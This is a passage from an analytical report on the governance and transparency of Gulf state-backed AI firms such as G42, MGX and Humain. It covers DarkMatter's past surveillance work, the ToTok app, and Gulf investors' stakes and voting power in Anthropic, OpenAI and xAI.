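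Like Abu Dhabi, some other jurisdictions limit public access to information about companies' beneficial owners. The European Union's top court struck down general public access to beneficial ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, and in 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their beneficial owners. Britain, however, keeps a public register. Confidentiality matters more in Abu Dhabi mainly because there are fewer other ways to find out who owns a company.

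### Courts, legislatures and state auditors

ADGM's courts apply English common law, and the zone describes them as independent. According to ADGM (2026), they had received more cases by 1 July 2026 than in all of 2025, most of them from parties who had chosen these courts. This is decent evidence that businesses trust them with commercial disputes. A supplier whom G42 had not paid, or an investor who thought MGX had broken its fund agreement, could take the claim to a serious court if the contract provided for it.

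Someone without a contract would be in a weaker position. Suppose a resident suspects that an AI system wrongly flagged them to the police. ADGM's courts handle civil and commercial matters, and federal criminal law still applies inside the zone, so the resident would probably have to go to the ordinary courts, where the rulers appoint the judges. The resident would first need to know which system was responsible. In Saudi Arabia, complaints against government bodies go to the Board of Grievances, an administrative court system that reports to the king. Humain is a company, so a dispute with it would more likely be commercial, but few Saudis would want to sue a company chaired by the crown prince.

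The UAE and Saudi Arabia have councils that can discuss government policy, but neither country has a legislature that can remove the ruler or crown prince who backs a company. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have state auditors with wide powers to inspect public money. These auditors could find waste that a private auditor would miss, but they report to the leadership rather than to an elected body.

### Reporters and employees

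The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law punishes spreading false news or rumours online with at least a year in prison. It also covers information that contradicts official announcements, so a reporter who disputes one could be prosecuted. Saudi law allows up to five years in prison for online material that harms public order or religious values. Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018. US intelligence concluded that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill him, which the crown prince denies.

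Gulf newspapers often cover G42, MGX and Humain, and much of what outsiders know about the companies' deals and appointments comes from this coverage. But it tends to follow company announcements. Foreign outlets ask awkward questions more often, since they can publish from abroad, but they still need visas and local sources.

Employees know more about these companies than reporters do, but they also risk more by speaking out. The UAE has no legal trade unions, and Saudi Arabia allows only workers' committees in larger companies. Many employees are foreigners whose right to live in the country depends on their job. ADGM requires companies to have effective arrangements for whistleblowing in good faith, which protects someone who reports a false invoice to the registrar. But an employee who gives a newspaper documents about a security contract could face a criminal case.

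Whistleblowers can also go to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which accepts tips from foreigners and can pay for them. This could matter for an investment manager like MGX that files forms with the commission. But the commission enforces only securities law, and US protection against retaliation is weak for people who work abroad.

### Two sets of international standards

The Santiago Principles are 24 voluntary practices that sovereign wealth funds agreed in 2008, when American and European politicians were worried about foreign states buying shares in Western companies. They cover a fund's legal basis, its institutions and its investments. A fund should publish its purpose, have its accounts audited every year and divide responsibilities clearly among its owner, board and managers. Principle 19 allows a fund to invest for non-financial reasons if it discloses this policy. Under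 Principle 20, a fund should not use privileged government information or inappropriate government influence when it competes with private investors.

Principle 20 is the most relevant to AI. A fund whose chairman is also the national security adviser might learn of a planned government contract before other investors do. The principle forbids using that knowledge, but members of the funds' international forum assess their own compliance every three years, and Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025) points out that nobody audits or scores the results. The forum's members held 75 per cent of the industry's assets in 2008 and now hold about half. Norway's fund left in 2016 and is still among the most open in the world, so whether a fund belongs to the forum is weak evidence of how open it is.

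The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has guidelines on state-owned enterprises that are better suited to companies than to funds. They recommend that a government separate its role as owner from its role as regulator, leave daily management to the company, and give boards the authority to do their job. They also recommend that large state-owned companies meet the same accounting and audit standards as listed ones. None of the three Gulf states is an OECD member, and the guidelines are not binding even on members.

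Humain is clearly a state-owned enterprise, since PIF and Aramco own all of it. Whether G42 is one is arguable, because the size of the state's stake is not public. A company can therefore avoid a disclosure standard for state-owned enterprises partly because it has not disclosed enough about its ownership for anyone to show that the standard applies.

### What the transparency scores measure

Global SWF rates 200 state-owned investors every year by answering 25 yes-or-no questions about each from public information. It groups the questions under governance (ten), sustainability (ten) and resilience (five), and each yes is worth four percentage points. The governance questions include whether a fund publishes its structure, audited accounts, investment criteria, portfolio details, total assets and yearly return. Funds see their draft scores and have five weeks to respond.

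PIF scored 100 per cent in 2025, up from 28 per cent in 2020, and Mubadala scored 92. QIA had gained 40 points since 2020, although it had recently stopped publishing its organisation chart. Qatar's two rated funds averaged 50. Libya's fund scored 84, which placed it next in the region after PIF, Mubadala and Oman's fund, so QIA and ADIA can have scored no higher than 84.

PIF did less well in 2026. Global SWF's *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026) gives perfect scores to nine investors, including Norway's fund but not PIF, so PIF missed at least one item. The full report is available only to subscribers. PIF still ranked joint first in the Middle East, a result that USSA International (2026) publicised in material filed under the US law on foreign agents.

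Comparing countries helps show what the scores measure. These are Global SWF's 2025 figures, all out of 100. A higher score on the corruption index means people see the public sector as less corrupt.

| Country | Funds rated | Average fund score | Freedom House score | Corruption index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3 | 91 | 98 | 84 |
| Libya | 1 | 84 | 9 | 18 |
| Qatar | 2 | 50 | 25 | 58 |
| UAE | 10 | 49 | 18 | 68 |
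| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 49 | 8 | 52 |

Across all 78 countries, the correlation between fund scores and freedom scores is 0.42, so differences in freedom account for less than a fifth of the variation in fund scores. Libya's fund scores well because it publishes the right documents. Saudi Arabia's four funds average 49, but PIF scores 100, so the other three average only about 32.

The scoreboard still has some value. PIF started publishing information that it used to keep private, and a public ranking probably helped. Global SWF warns that a fund that has "ticked certain boxes" is not necessarily more trustworthy. It does not charge funds for the rating, and it discloses that 45 of the 200 investors have subscribed to its data or sent people to its courses. Some of its choices are odd for a measure of governance. Since 2026, one of the 25 items has covered adopting or investing in AI, so an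 AI investment can raise a fund's score in a ranking that people cite as evidence of good governance.

The larger problem is that the scores rate a fund's published policies and reports, but not whether each company it owns publishes anything or whether the fund's chairman has other jobs that conflict with that role. Khaleej Times' *UAE's Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026) reports that Global SWF counts MGX's deals as part of Mubadala's spending. But Mubadala's score of 92 per cent provides no assurance about MGX's records, and still less about G42's. A fund can also get a yes for having a governance structure that the ruler can overrule.

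Norway's fund would be more open than the Gulf funds even if all the scores were equal. It names every company in which it holds shares and, before most shareholder meetings, publishes how it will vote. Parliament can question the finance minister about the holdings and the votes. Norwegians can therefore find out about an investment they dislike and vote for a party that would sell it.

### The $100 billion announcement

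On 8 September 2026 ADGM announced its results for the first half of the year and reported more than $100 billion in AI money. The release's summary describes the sum as capital "deployed from ADGM" by institutions there, but the release later describes it as investment "held by entities" in the zone. Gulf News' *ADGM assets jump 54%, workforce nears 50,000* used the first description, and The National's *ADGM's workforce nears 50,000 as financial hub adds more asset managers* (2026) used the second.

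Suppose investors have promised $10 billion to a fund in the zone, and the fund has so far put $4 billion into a holding company there, which buys shares in an American AI developer. The fund has deployed $4 billion. Someone who adds the holding company's assets to the fund's full size would get $14 billion. If the shares then double in value, the holding company's assets rise by another $4 billion, although nobody has invested more.

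ADGM did not identify the institutions or assets in the figure or explain the calculation, as Finance Magnates' *ADGM Workforce Grows by Nearly 2,000 in Q2 as Licenses Near 14,000* noted. Dina's *Abu Dhabi says $100bn of AI capital sits in its financial centre* (2026) pointed out the two wordings and traced roughly half the total to MGX's $49 billion fund. This is plausible, since the release says MGX anchors the total, but it leaves about $50 billion without a clear source. The release also mentions RIQ, an insurance-technology platform that had signed a preliminary agreement with the reinsurer Swiss Re, but it is unclear whether any of RIQ's money counts towards the total.

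Some of the money also comes from outside Abu Dhabi, since MGX's fund has foreign investors. By comparison, state-owned investors across the Middle East and North Africa put $102 billion into all industries in the first nine months of 2026, according to Khaleej Times. AI capital of $100 billion in one financial zone is possible if it built up over several years and includes rising share prices, but it would be hard to believe as a measure of recent spending.

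This may just be careless drafting, since press releases are not audited and financial centres everywhere like to publicise large figures. But ADGM regulates MGX, and in this release it used the size of a firm it licenses to advertise itself. A short note giving the date, the institutions and the method would have answered most of the questions. Two specialist news sites raised those questions within the ordinary limits of business reporting, which suggests that outsiders can scrutinise a public claim more effectively than a confidential register.

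### Patience, outside investors and American secrecy

Defenders of state ownership argue that a state is a patient owner. It does not need to please the stock market every quarter, so it can pay for research that takes ten years and has less reason to rush out a product or hide a bad result. There is some evidence of patience, since Gulf funds stepped up their dealmaking after the Iran war began, as Fortune reported. It has limits, though. Qatar ran a budget deficit of $5.8 billion, and Khaleej Times reports that this could lead to the first withdrawal from QIA. (QIA did move money to the finance ministry in the 2017 blockade, so it would not be entirely new.)

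Even if an owner were completely patient, that would not justify much secrecy. Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests for future generations and still publishes its holdings. A patient owner might reasonably ask to publish accounts yearly instead of quarterly, or to wait before revealing a research project, but it has no obvious need to hide who controls a company.

MGX's outside investors provide a check that did not exist when the emirate supplied all the money. They include regional sovereign funds and global pension funds, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). Such investors normally receive audited accounts and regular valuations, and can object if the manager buys an asset from a related company at an inflated price.

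Scrutiny by outside investors mostly protects the investors themselves. The reports they receive are usually confidential, and a pension fund that has a good return and wants a place in the next fund has little reason to complain in public. Some of the outside investors are themselves Gulf states. Useful information could still become public, though. California makes its public pension funds disclose their commitments, returns and fees for private funds, so one that invested with MGX would have to publish at least those figures. This would reveal less about G42, because investing in MGX's fund does not give an investor a right to see G42's accounts.

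The strongest reply is that it is unfair to single out Abu Dhabi on company filings alone. American AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to publish accounts before a stock-market listing either. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, does not require a public list of shareholders, while ADGM requires an ordinary company to confirm its directors and shareholdings every year.

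Litigation, former employees and state officials have forced disclosures and concessions from American developers. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put its founders' private emails on the public record. In 2024 former employees exposed exit agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI dropped the terms. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured conditions before OpenAI could restructure in 2025. A G42 or Humain employee who tried to expose similar practices would have no union and a much more restricted press, and could be accusing a company whose chairman helps to run the state.

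## When AI companies serve the security services

Outside scrutiny matters most when an AI company works for the police or an intelligence agency, because the people whose data it handles never chose to deal with it. Most governments buy technology for these agencies from private firms, and much of it has ordinary uses, such as finding stolen cars. But a supplier can gradually become part of state surveillance. Government contracts give it data, its managers and engineers come from the agencies or answer to the same leaders, and eventually nobody checks the agencies' requests before the company fulfills them.

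A company that runs street cameras, medical records and a messaging app for the state may already hold data showing whom a journalist met last week, even if the state had a good reason for each contract. In a country with independent courts, a security agency would usually need a warrant to get that data, and the company's lawyers could contest it. These safeguards sometimes fail, and democracies also issue secret orders. The safeguards are weaker in Abu Dhabi, where G42's chairman is also the national security adviser. No public evidence shows that G42 has answered such a request, but the record on DarkMatter, an older company, is much fuller.

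### DarkMatter

Faisal Al Bannai, who now chairs the defence group EDGE, founded DarkMatter in Abu Dhabi in about 2014. DarkMatter described itself as a purely defensive cybersecurity company. The best account of its other work is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which prosecutors promised to drop charges against three former managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, if they met certain conditions. The three admitted the facts under oath.

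Prosecutors called the employer only "U.A.E. CO", but Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program* identified it as DarkMatter. DarkMatter Group (2025) confirmed in a later court filing that it had employed all three men, and its dates for Baier's employment match the prosecutors'.

The work began legally. From about 2009 an American contractor trained and supported an Emirati government agency under US State Department licences. The last agreement, signed in 2014, barred everyone involved from targeting Americans. One contract was code-named Raven, and many of its staff had worked in US intelligence.

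Around the start of 2016 the UAE moved the work to DarkMatter, which lacked the expertise for it. DarkMatter offered Raven's managers more money, and they kept working in the same building at the same terminals. Their old employer had warned them that they would need a new US licence, but they never got one.

After the move, no outside party could set conditions. Baier now took orders from an Emirati agency, and Adams briefed the agency's leaders on operations against targets it had approved. Agency staff and DarkMatter's foreign employees worked in the same building. The earlier arrangement was also flawed, since its ban on targeting Americans did not protect Emirati or Saudi dissidents.

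The group's main tool, Karma, could break into an iPhone without its owner touching anything. In May 2016 DarkMatter paid an American company about $750,000 for the exploit behind it, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The group added malware and hid where its attacks came from. After a software update weakened Karma, DarkMatter spent more than $1.3 million on a package with a newer exploit. The second version succeeded in 90 to 95 per cent of attempts until another update in August 2017. The managers' staff used the two versions in thousands of operations.

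The men agreed to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000. They also agreed never again to hold a US security clearance or work for Emirati security bodies. Each payment equals prosecutors' minimum calculation of the man's gains after US income tax, so the penalties did little more than take back the proceeds. Lawfare, a US legal publication, called this kind of agreement extraordinarily lenient, although the department had never before charged hacking as a violation of arms-export rules. The charges did not cover DarkMatter or the Emirati agency.

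Loujain Alhathloul, who campaigned for Saudi women's right to drive, filed suit in Oregon against DarkMatter and the three men in December 2021. She alleges that they hacked her iPhone for the UAE under the code name "Purple Sword", according to the Center for Justice and Accountability's *U.S. Export of Cybersurveillance to Repressive Regimes*, a case history by some of her lawyers. Emirati agents detained her in March 2018 and sent her to Saudi Arabia, where she says officials tortured her. Saudi authorities deny the torture, and DarkMatter denies the hacking.

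According to EFF, a digital-rights group that also represents her, the judge let her computer-hacking claims proceed in August 2025 but dismissed those under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law. The defendants then asked for permission to appeal early. Her lawyers still listed the case as active in July 2026.

The managers' admissions are of limited help to Alhathloul. They describe the system but do not name her or any other victim. Her complaint cites posts from November 2017 in its account of her time in the United States, and by then the August update had made the second Karma much less effective. Karma still worked on phones without the update, and the group had other methods, so her lawyers may have to show which method the group used.

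The judge accepted jurisdiction because Alhathloul's phone was allegedly in the United States when the hackers took data from it, and because American companies had supplied the exploits. Someone the group hacked in Abu Dhabi with tools from outside the United States would probably have no case in Oregon. In Access Now's *Motion to Appear as Amici Curiae* (2023), rights groups argued that victims have no meaningful alternative court or remedy.

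### ToTok

ToTok, a messaging and calling app, could collect data without hacking anyone. It appeared in 2019 in the UAE, which had long blocked WhatsApp and FaceTime calls. The block gave people a strong reason to install an app they might otherwise have ignored. Emirati media promoted it to foreign residents as a free way to phone home, according to the Associated Press' *Popular UAE chat app ToTok a government spy tool*.

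That December, The New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool* reported that the Emirati government used ToTok to track users' conversations, movements and contacts. The reporters relied on American officials who knew of a classified assessment, and on their own investigation. They concluded that the publisher, Breej Holding, was most likely a front for DarkMatter. They also linked the app to Pax AI, a data-mining firm with offices in the same building as the UAE's signals intelligence agency.

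Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, examined ToTok and found that users handed over photos, videos and even their location themselves, according to CentrumXP's *Popularny komunikator ToTok okazal sie rzadowym narzedziem szpiegowskim*. The app did not need an exploit or a hidden backdoor. A researcher with a copy of an app can see what it collects and sends, but not who reads the data on the server. The public's evidence about who reads ToTok's data is mainly the officials' description of a document that the public cannot see.

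Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores. Apple told Fortune (2019) that it was investigating, while Google cited an unspecified "policy issue", according to the German broadcaster DW. Google restored the app in January 2020 and removed it again in February. ToTok's developers denied that it was a spying tool. Neither company appears to have published technical findings, so the removals are weak evidence of what happened to the data.

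### From DarkMatter and ToTok to G42

Press reports identified G42 as ToTok's sole registered shareholder. This is a stronger link than a shared office building because a registered shareholder has legal rights over the company, but it does not establish who could read users' messages.

According to The Wire China, a news site covering Chinese business, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, became head of Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary, in 2015. (The Israeli spyware called Pegasus is unrelated.) Zhou Xiaodong, chief technology officer of G42's subsidiary Presight when the site reported on the company in late 2023, had also worked at Pegasus. DarkMatter's founder, Al Bannai, went to EDGE and the government's research council, and EDGE now owns KATIM, the secure-phone brand DarkMatter launched. People and assets from DarkMatter have therefore reached both of Abu Dhabi's centres of authority over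 AI.

People who worked at Pegasus did not necessarily take part in Karma. The admitted facts concern a separate group of foreign staff. Pegasus also had other business, including an agreement with Huawei on smart-city and public-safety technology. Experienced engineers were scarce in Abu Dhabi, so some would have moved between its few large technology companies anyway.

The US agreement bars the three men from working for several other companies, but the companies' names are redacted in the public copy, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of those companies later became part of G42.

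| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DarkMatter managers ran hacking operations for an Emirati agency | The managers' admissions; DarkMatter denies hacking | Documented for the managers |
| Peng Xiao headed a DarkMatter subsidiary | Reporting by The Wire China | Documented |
| G42 was ToTok's sole registered shareholder | Press reports of company registration | Reported registered fact |
| Breej Holding was a front for DarkMatter | The New York Times' investigation | Inference |
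| Emirati intelligence used ToTok's data | Officials citing a classified assessment; the developers deny it | Alleged |
| G42 gives customers' data to security agencies today | Shared leadership and its history | Possible, no public proof |

### Policing, health data and defence

Presight is open about its police work. At the 2023 World Police Summit, Zhou called law enforcement "our main pillar", The Wire China reported. The company exhibited a forensic lab for processing material from phones, laptops and servers, and a police robot dog. Its customers have included the UAE government, the Maldives police and Kazakhstan's capital, Astana. In February 2025 it signed a six-year, $190 million contract with Astana for a smart-city project covering traffic, public safety and public services.

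Police forces in many democracies buy similar tools. The forensic lab could use the same software to help convict a child abuser or to identify who sent a reporter a document. Whether the second search is possible depends on who must authorise it and whether anybody later reviews the record. If Presight's engineers maintain a system after installing it, a foreign buyer also needs to know whether they can see its data from Abu Dhabi.

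G42's health business raises a similar problem with genetic data, which people cannot change. Its healthcare company, M42, has more than 480 clinics in 26 countries, and G42 has worked on a programme to build a genetic dataset covering much of the UAE's population. Such a dataset can help doctors diagnose rare diseases and choose drugs. It could also help police identify someone who never gave a sample, because relatives share long stretches of DNA. No public evidence shows that Emirati security agencies have used the dataset this way.

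Core42, the group's cloud company, agreed in February 2026 to build a cloud for the UAE's financial sector with the central bank. One group could thus hold police, medical and financial data. The subsidiaries may keep their records strictly apart despite their common ownership. But a rule against combining the records would need strong enforcement, because the same senior people direct the group.

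EDGE openly works for the military. Abu Dhabi formed it in 2019 from more than 25 companies, and its products include missiles, electronic-warfare equipment, autonomous systems and cyber technology. Its buyers know they are dealing with an arms maker, whereas a patient at an M42 clinic has no reason to think about security agencies. G42 also has defence links, having formed a joint venture with Rafael, an Israeli state-owned arms company, to sell AI and data products, according to Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations UAE’s AI alliances expose it to*.

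The clearest Saudi surveillance case involves foreign spyware. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia ordered to pay £3m to UK dissident targeted with Pegasus* reports that in January 2026 a judge at Britain's High Court ordered the kingdom to pay about £3 million to Ghanem Al-Masarir, a satirist living in London. The judge found a compelling basis for concluding that Saudi Arabia or its agents had directed or authorised the hacking of his iPhones with Pegasus, spyware made by Israel's NSO Group. NSO has refused to say whether it sold Pegasus to the kingdom.

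The Saudi Data and AI Authority and the interior ministry use Baseer, a camera-analysis system, to manage crowds of pilgrims. Crowd control at Mecca saves lives, but the same cameras could track individuals. The authority is a government body, not a company. Humain, which is less than two years old, has not been involved in any known case comparable to DarkMatter. The Al-Masarir case suggests a state can obtain powerful surveillance tools without an AI company of its own. Owning one matters more for ongoing access to the data people give to hospitals, banks and city services.

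### G42's privacy promises and how to test them

G42 told The Wire China that it develops "responsible AI solutions" with partners who share its values, and that clients had responded very positively to its work on AI ethics and governance. At a conference in November 2023, Xiao said that G42 had frameworks for data privacy and classification, but he did not describe them. According to Circuit, he added that a vendor loses control of a system once the customer has it and "cannot be held accountable" for its use.

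Xiao has a point about software that a customer runs on its own machines, but the argument is weaker for cloud services, where the supplier may manage the computers, record who logs in and be able to suspend an account. G42 could also write limits into a police contract and refuse to maintain a system that broke them. But a supplier that watches its customers closely enough to catch abuse can also see more of their data.

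G42 has since added to its commitments. In 2025 it launched a Responsible AI Foundation with Microsoft, and in February 2026 it signed an agreement with Credo AI, an American company that sells AI governance software. These steps may improve how G42 tests and documents its products, but they would reveal little about who can obtain a named person's records unless they also covered government requests.

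Encryption offers a better test because an outside engineer can check the design. If a hospital encrypts its files with keys that only it holds, G42 cannot read them in storage, even under orders. AI systems usually have to decrypt data to work on it, which could let G42 read it then. Some chips can shield data from the machine's operator during processing and produce a signed record of which program is running, which a foreign customer could verify itself. None of these measures would protect patients if the hospital handed over the keys.

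Access logs could cover some of what encryption does not. G42 could send a copy of every log entry directly to an auditor abroad, so that nobody in Abu Dhabi could later delete an entry undetected. The auditor would need to be free to choose which entries to inspect and to publish bad results. G42 could also report how many government requests it receives and refuses, as Microsoft does. If Emirati law forbids such a report, G42 could at least tell customers that before they sign.

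Microsoft is well placed to ask for these measures because it supplies much of G42's cloud and has a seat on G42's board. A supplier can act against a security agency. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, but only after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

Former employees and court-ordered documents could reveal requests that were never logged. The Oregon lawsuit may produce such documents, but they would concern DarkMatter's conduct before 2020, not what G42 does with data now.

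## What Gulf investors hold in frontier AI developers and what influence it brings

A ruler in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh can direct a local AI company through its chairman, but the rulers' funds are minority shareholders among dozens of others in the American companies that train the most capable models, and cannot give orders there. Any influence has to come from votes or from soft power, here meaning influence based on hopes of future money, contracts or permits rather than legal rights.

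### The rounds, from 2024 to November 2026

A private company raises money in rounds, each of which sets a share price and therefore a valuation for the company. These are the main rounds and share sales in which Gulf investors took part.

| Date | Developer | Gulf investor | Round | Total raised | Valuation | Investor's own amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024 | Anthropic | ATIC Third, linked to Mubadala | Sale of FTX's shares | $0.9bn | about $17bn | about $500m |
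| Dec 2024 | xAI | QIA | Series C | $6bn | not announced | not public |
| 2025 | OpenAI | MGX | Private round | up to $40bn | $300bn | not public |
| Sep 2025 | Anthropic | QIA | Series F | $13bn | $183bn | not public |
| Jan–Feb 2026 | xAI | MGX, QIA, Humain | Series E | $20bn | not announced | Humain $3bn |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | MGX, QIA | Series G | $30bn | $380bn | not public |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | MGX | Private round | $122bn | $852bn | not public |
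| May 2026 | Anthropic | MGX, QIA | Series H | $65bn | $965bn | not public |
| Jun 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI | PIF (reported) | Stock-market listing | less than $81.3bn | about $1.7tn | $1bn–$5bn sought |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | MGX and other UAE investors | Private round | $11bn at first, later $15bn | $1.25tn | up to $10bn discussed |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | MGX | Stock-market listing | $81.3bn | about $1.5tn | not public |

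QIA has backed Anthropic three times (Darasha, *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). A person familiar with its first investment told Semafor that the fund regards large language models as infrastructure, much like mobile networks (*Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round*, 2025). MGX already owned some Anthropic shares when it became one of the lead investors in the February 2026 round (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*).

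Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each at its listing on 19 November, according to The National's *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (2026). MGX bought more shares in the listing.

OpenAI's autumn funding round shrank while it was under way. In October the company wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and UAE funds including MGX were discussing a joint investment of up to $10 billion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). By 25 October the valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion, and the UAE investors and the American firm Coatue were leading the round, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). The first $11 billion arrived on 6 November, and MGX took part, according to investors cited in *OpenAI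 gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Less than a week later the total was $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. The UAE group's final contribution does not appear to be public.

The Saudi state's known holdings are in xAI and SpaceX. According to Mousa, in *Gulf sovereign funds line up multibillion-dollar bids for SpaceX IPO*, PIF committed between $1 billion and $5 billion to the SpaceX listing, but investors often receive fewer shares than they ask for. Kuwait's fund made a commitment in the same range.

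The most precise figure for any Gulf holding comes from Kingdom Holding, Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal's investment company, in which PIF has a minority stake. Kingdom owns 42.4 million SpaceX shares, or 0.34 per cent of the company, worth about $6.83 billion after the first day of trading, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026). The figure is public because Kingdom trades on the Saudi exchange and had to report it. SpaceX's filing left out its Gulf investors because their stakes were below the reporting threshold, according to Semafor's *Gulf’s SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026).

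The listings should make the holdings clearer. Large investment managers, including PIF and Mubadala, report their American shares to the US Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. The first filings to cover Anthropic are due in February 2027.

Not every Gulf investor is state-linked. The founder of Damac, a private Dubai property company, says its investments in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are gaining a few billion dollars a month. So when a funding round is reported to include "UAE investors", some of them may be private.

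### How much of each company the money buys

If a Gulf fund had put $500 million into Anthropic's Series H, it would have supplied less than 1 per cent of the round and owned about 0.05 per cent of the company. This is based on the $965 billion valuation, which included the new money. Anthropic later issued 980 million new shares in its listing, about 5 per cent of the total, which would have slightly reduced the fund's stake.

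In earlier years, $500 million bought a much larger stake in Anthropic. ATIC Third spent that amount in March 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares, and got roughly 3 per cent of the company. In September 2025, the same amount would have bought 0.27 per cent.

MGX owns far more than the hypothetical fund. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that its Anthropic stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. The stake is worth that gain plus what MGX paid for it, so more than $20 billion. At $97.17 a share the whole company was worth about $1.76 trillion, so MGX owns at least 1.1 per cent, compared with about 1.4 per cent for each of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Abu Dhabi's total would be higher if ATIC Third kept its shares, but whether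 it did does not appear to be public.

MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, but contributed only a small part of it. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together provided $110 billion, and individual investors more than $3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. If those figures are complete, MGX and all the other institutions together invested less than $9 billion, so MGX bought at most about 1 per cent of OpenAI in that round. It already held shares from earlier rounds.

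Humain called itself a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI when it invested $3 billion (Semafor, *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). xAI's merger with SpaceX valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, which left Humain with about 0.25 per cent of it.

MGX's new $49 billion fund will not change these proportions much. MGX plans to spend around $10 billion a year and wants to manage more than $100 billion in total, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. A year of that spending would have covered 15 per cent of Anthropic's Series H, and MGX also has to pay for data centres, chips and drug discovery.

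### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, separates cash-flow rights from control rights more sharply than most. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five classes of share it sets out.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
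| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Limited matters only |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. It appoints most of the directors but does not run the company and cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

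If MGX holds 1.2 per cent of Anthropic, all in Class A shares, it has about 0.6 per cent of the general vote (1.2 per cent of 49.9 per cent). Allowing for the Class N shares would raise that figure slightly. If MGX's own shares are Class N, it has no general vote. A co-founder has a similar financial stake but also one of the seven votes that direct the Class F share. Any four co-founders can outvote every other shareholder, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

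Buying more shares would not help, because the Class F share's weight adjusts so that it always carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The exception is when the co-founders cannot reach a majority. The Class F share then generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders, who therefore decide the matter. The seven co-founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, so this would take an abstention, a departure or a question that needs more than a simple majority.

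Anthropic added the co-founders' control late. Its first confidential draft had no founder share and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts. The share has no expiry date, but it lapses 450 days after the number of eligible co-founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not appoint. A sovereign fund can wait decades for that, but the trust would still choose most of the directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also move to staggered three-year terms, which slow takeovers.

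Critics have long doubted that the trust is independent in practice. Before the prospectus, AI Lab Watch objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and concludes from the filing that the co-founders and employees together can still overrule it. These weaknesses give power to insiders, so a Gulf fund could exploit them only by first persuading the co-founders.

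Investors can also influence a company through its board. Spark Capital, which had invested $75 million in 2023, was the only venture firm known to have a seat on Anthropic's board in the run-up to the listing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had invested more than $4.5 billion and owned about 1 per cent. Investing early, when the company had fewer alternatives, evidently mattered more than the amount invested.

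### OpenAI and TikTok

OpenAI gives its outside investors even less say over the board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the directors of the business. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent but did not gain control. No Gulf investor is known to have a seat on OpenAI's board.

MGX has the formal rights in TikTok's American business that it lacks at the AI developers. US law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell control or leave the country. Khan (2025) reported in *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* that Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX were negotiating for stakes and board seats in September 2025. When the new venture started in January 2026, it announced that each of the three owned 15 per cent. Its seven board members included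 David Scott, an MGX executive, and Silver Lake's Egon Durban, who also sits on G42's board.

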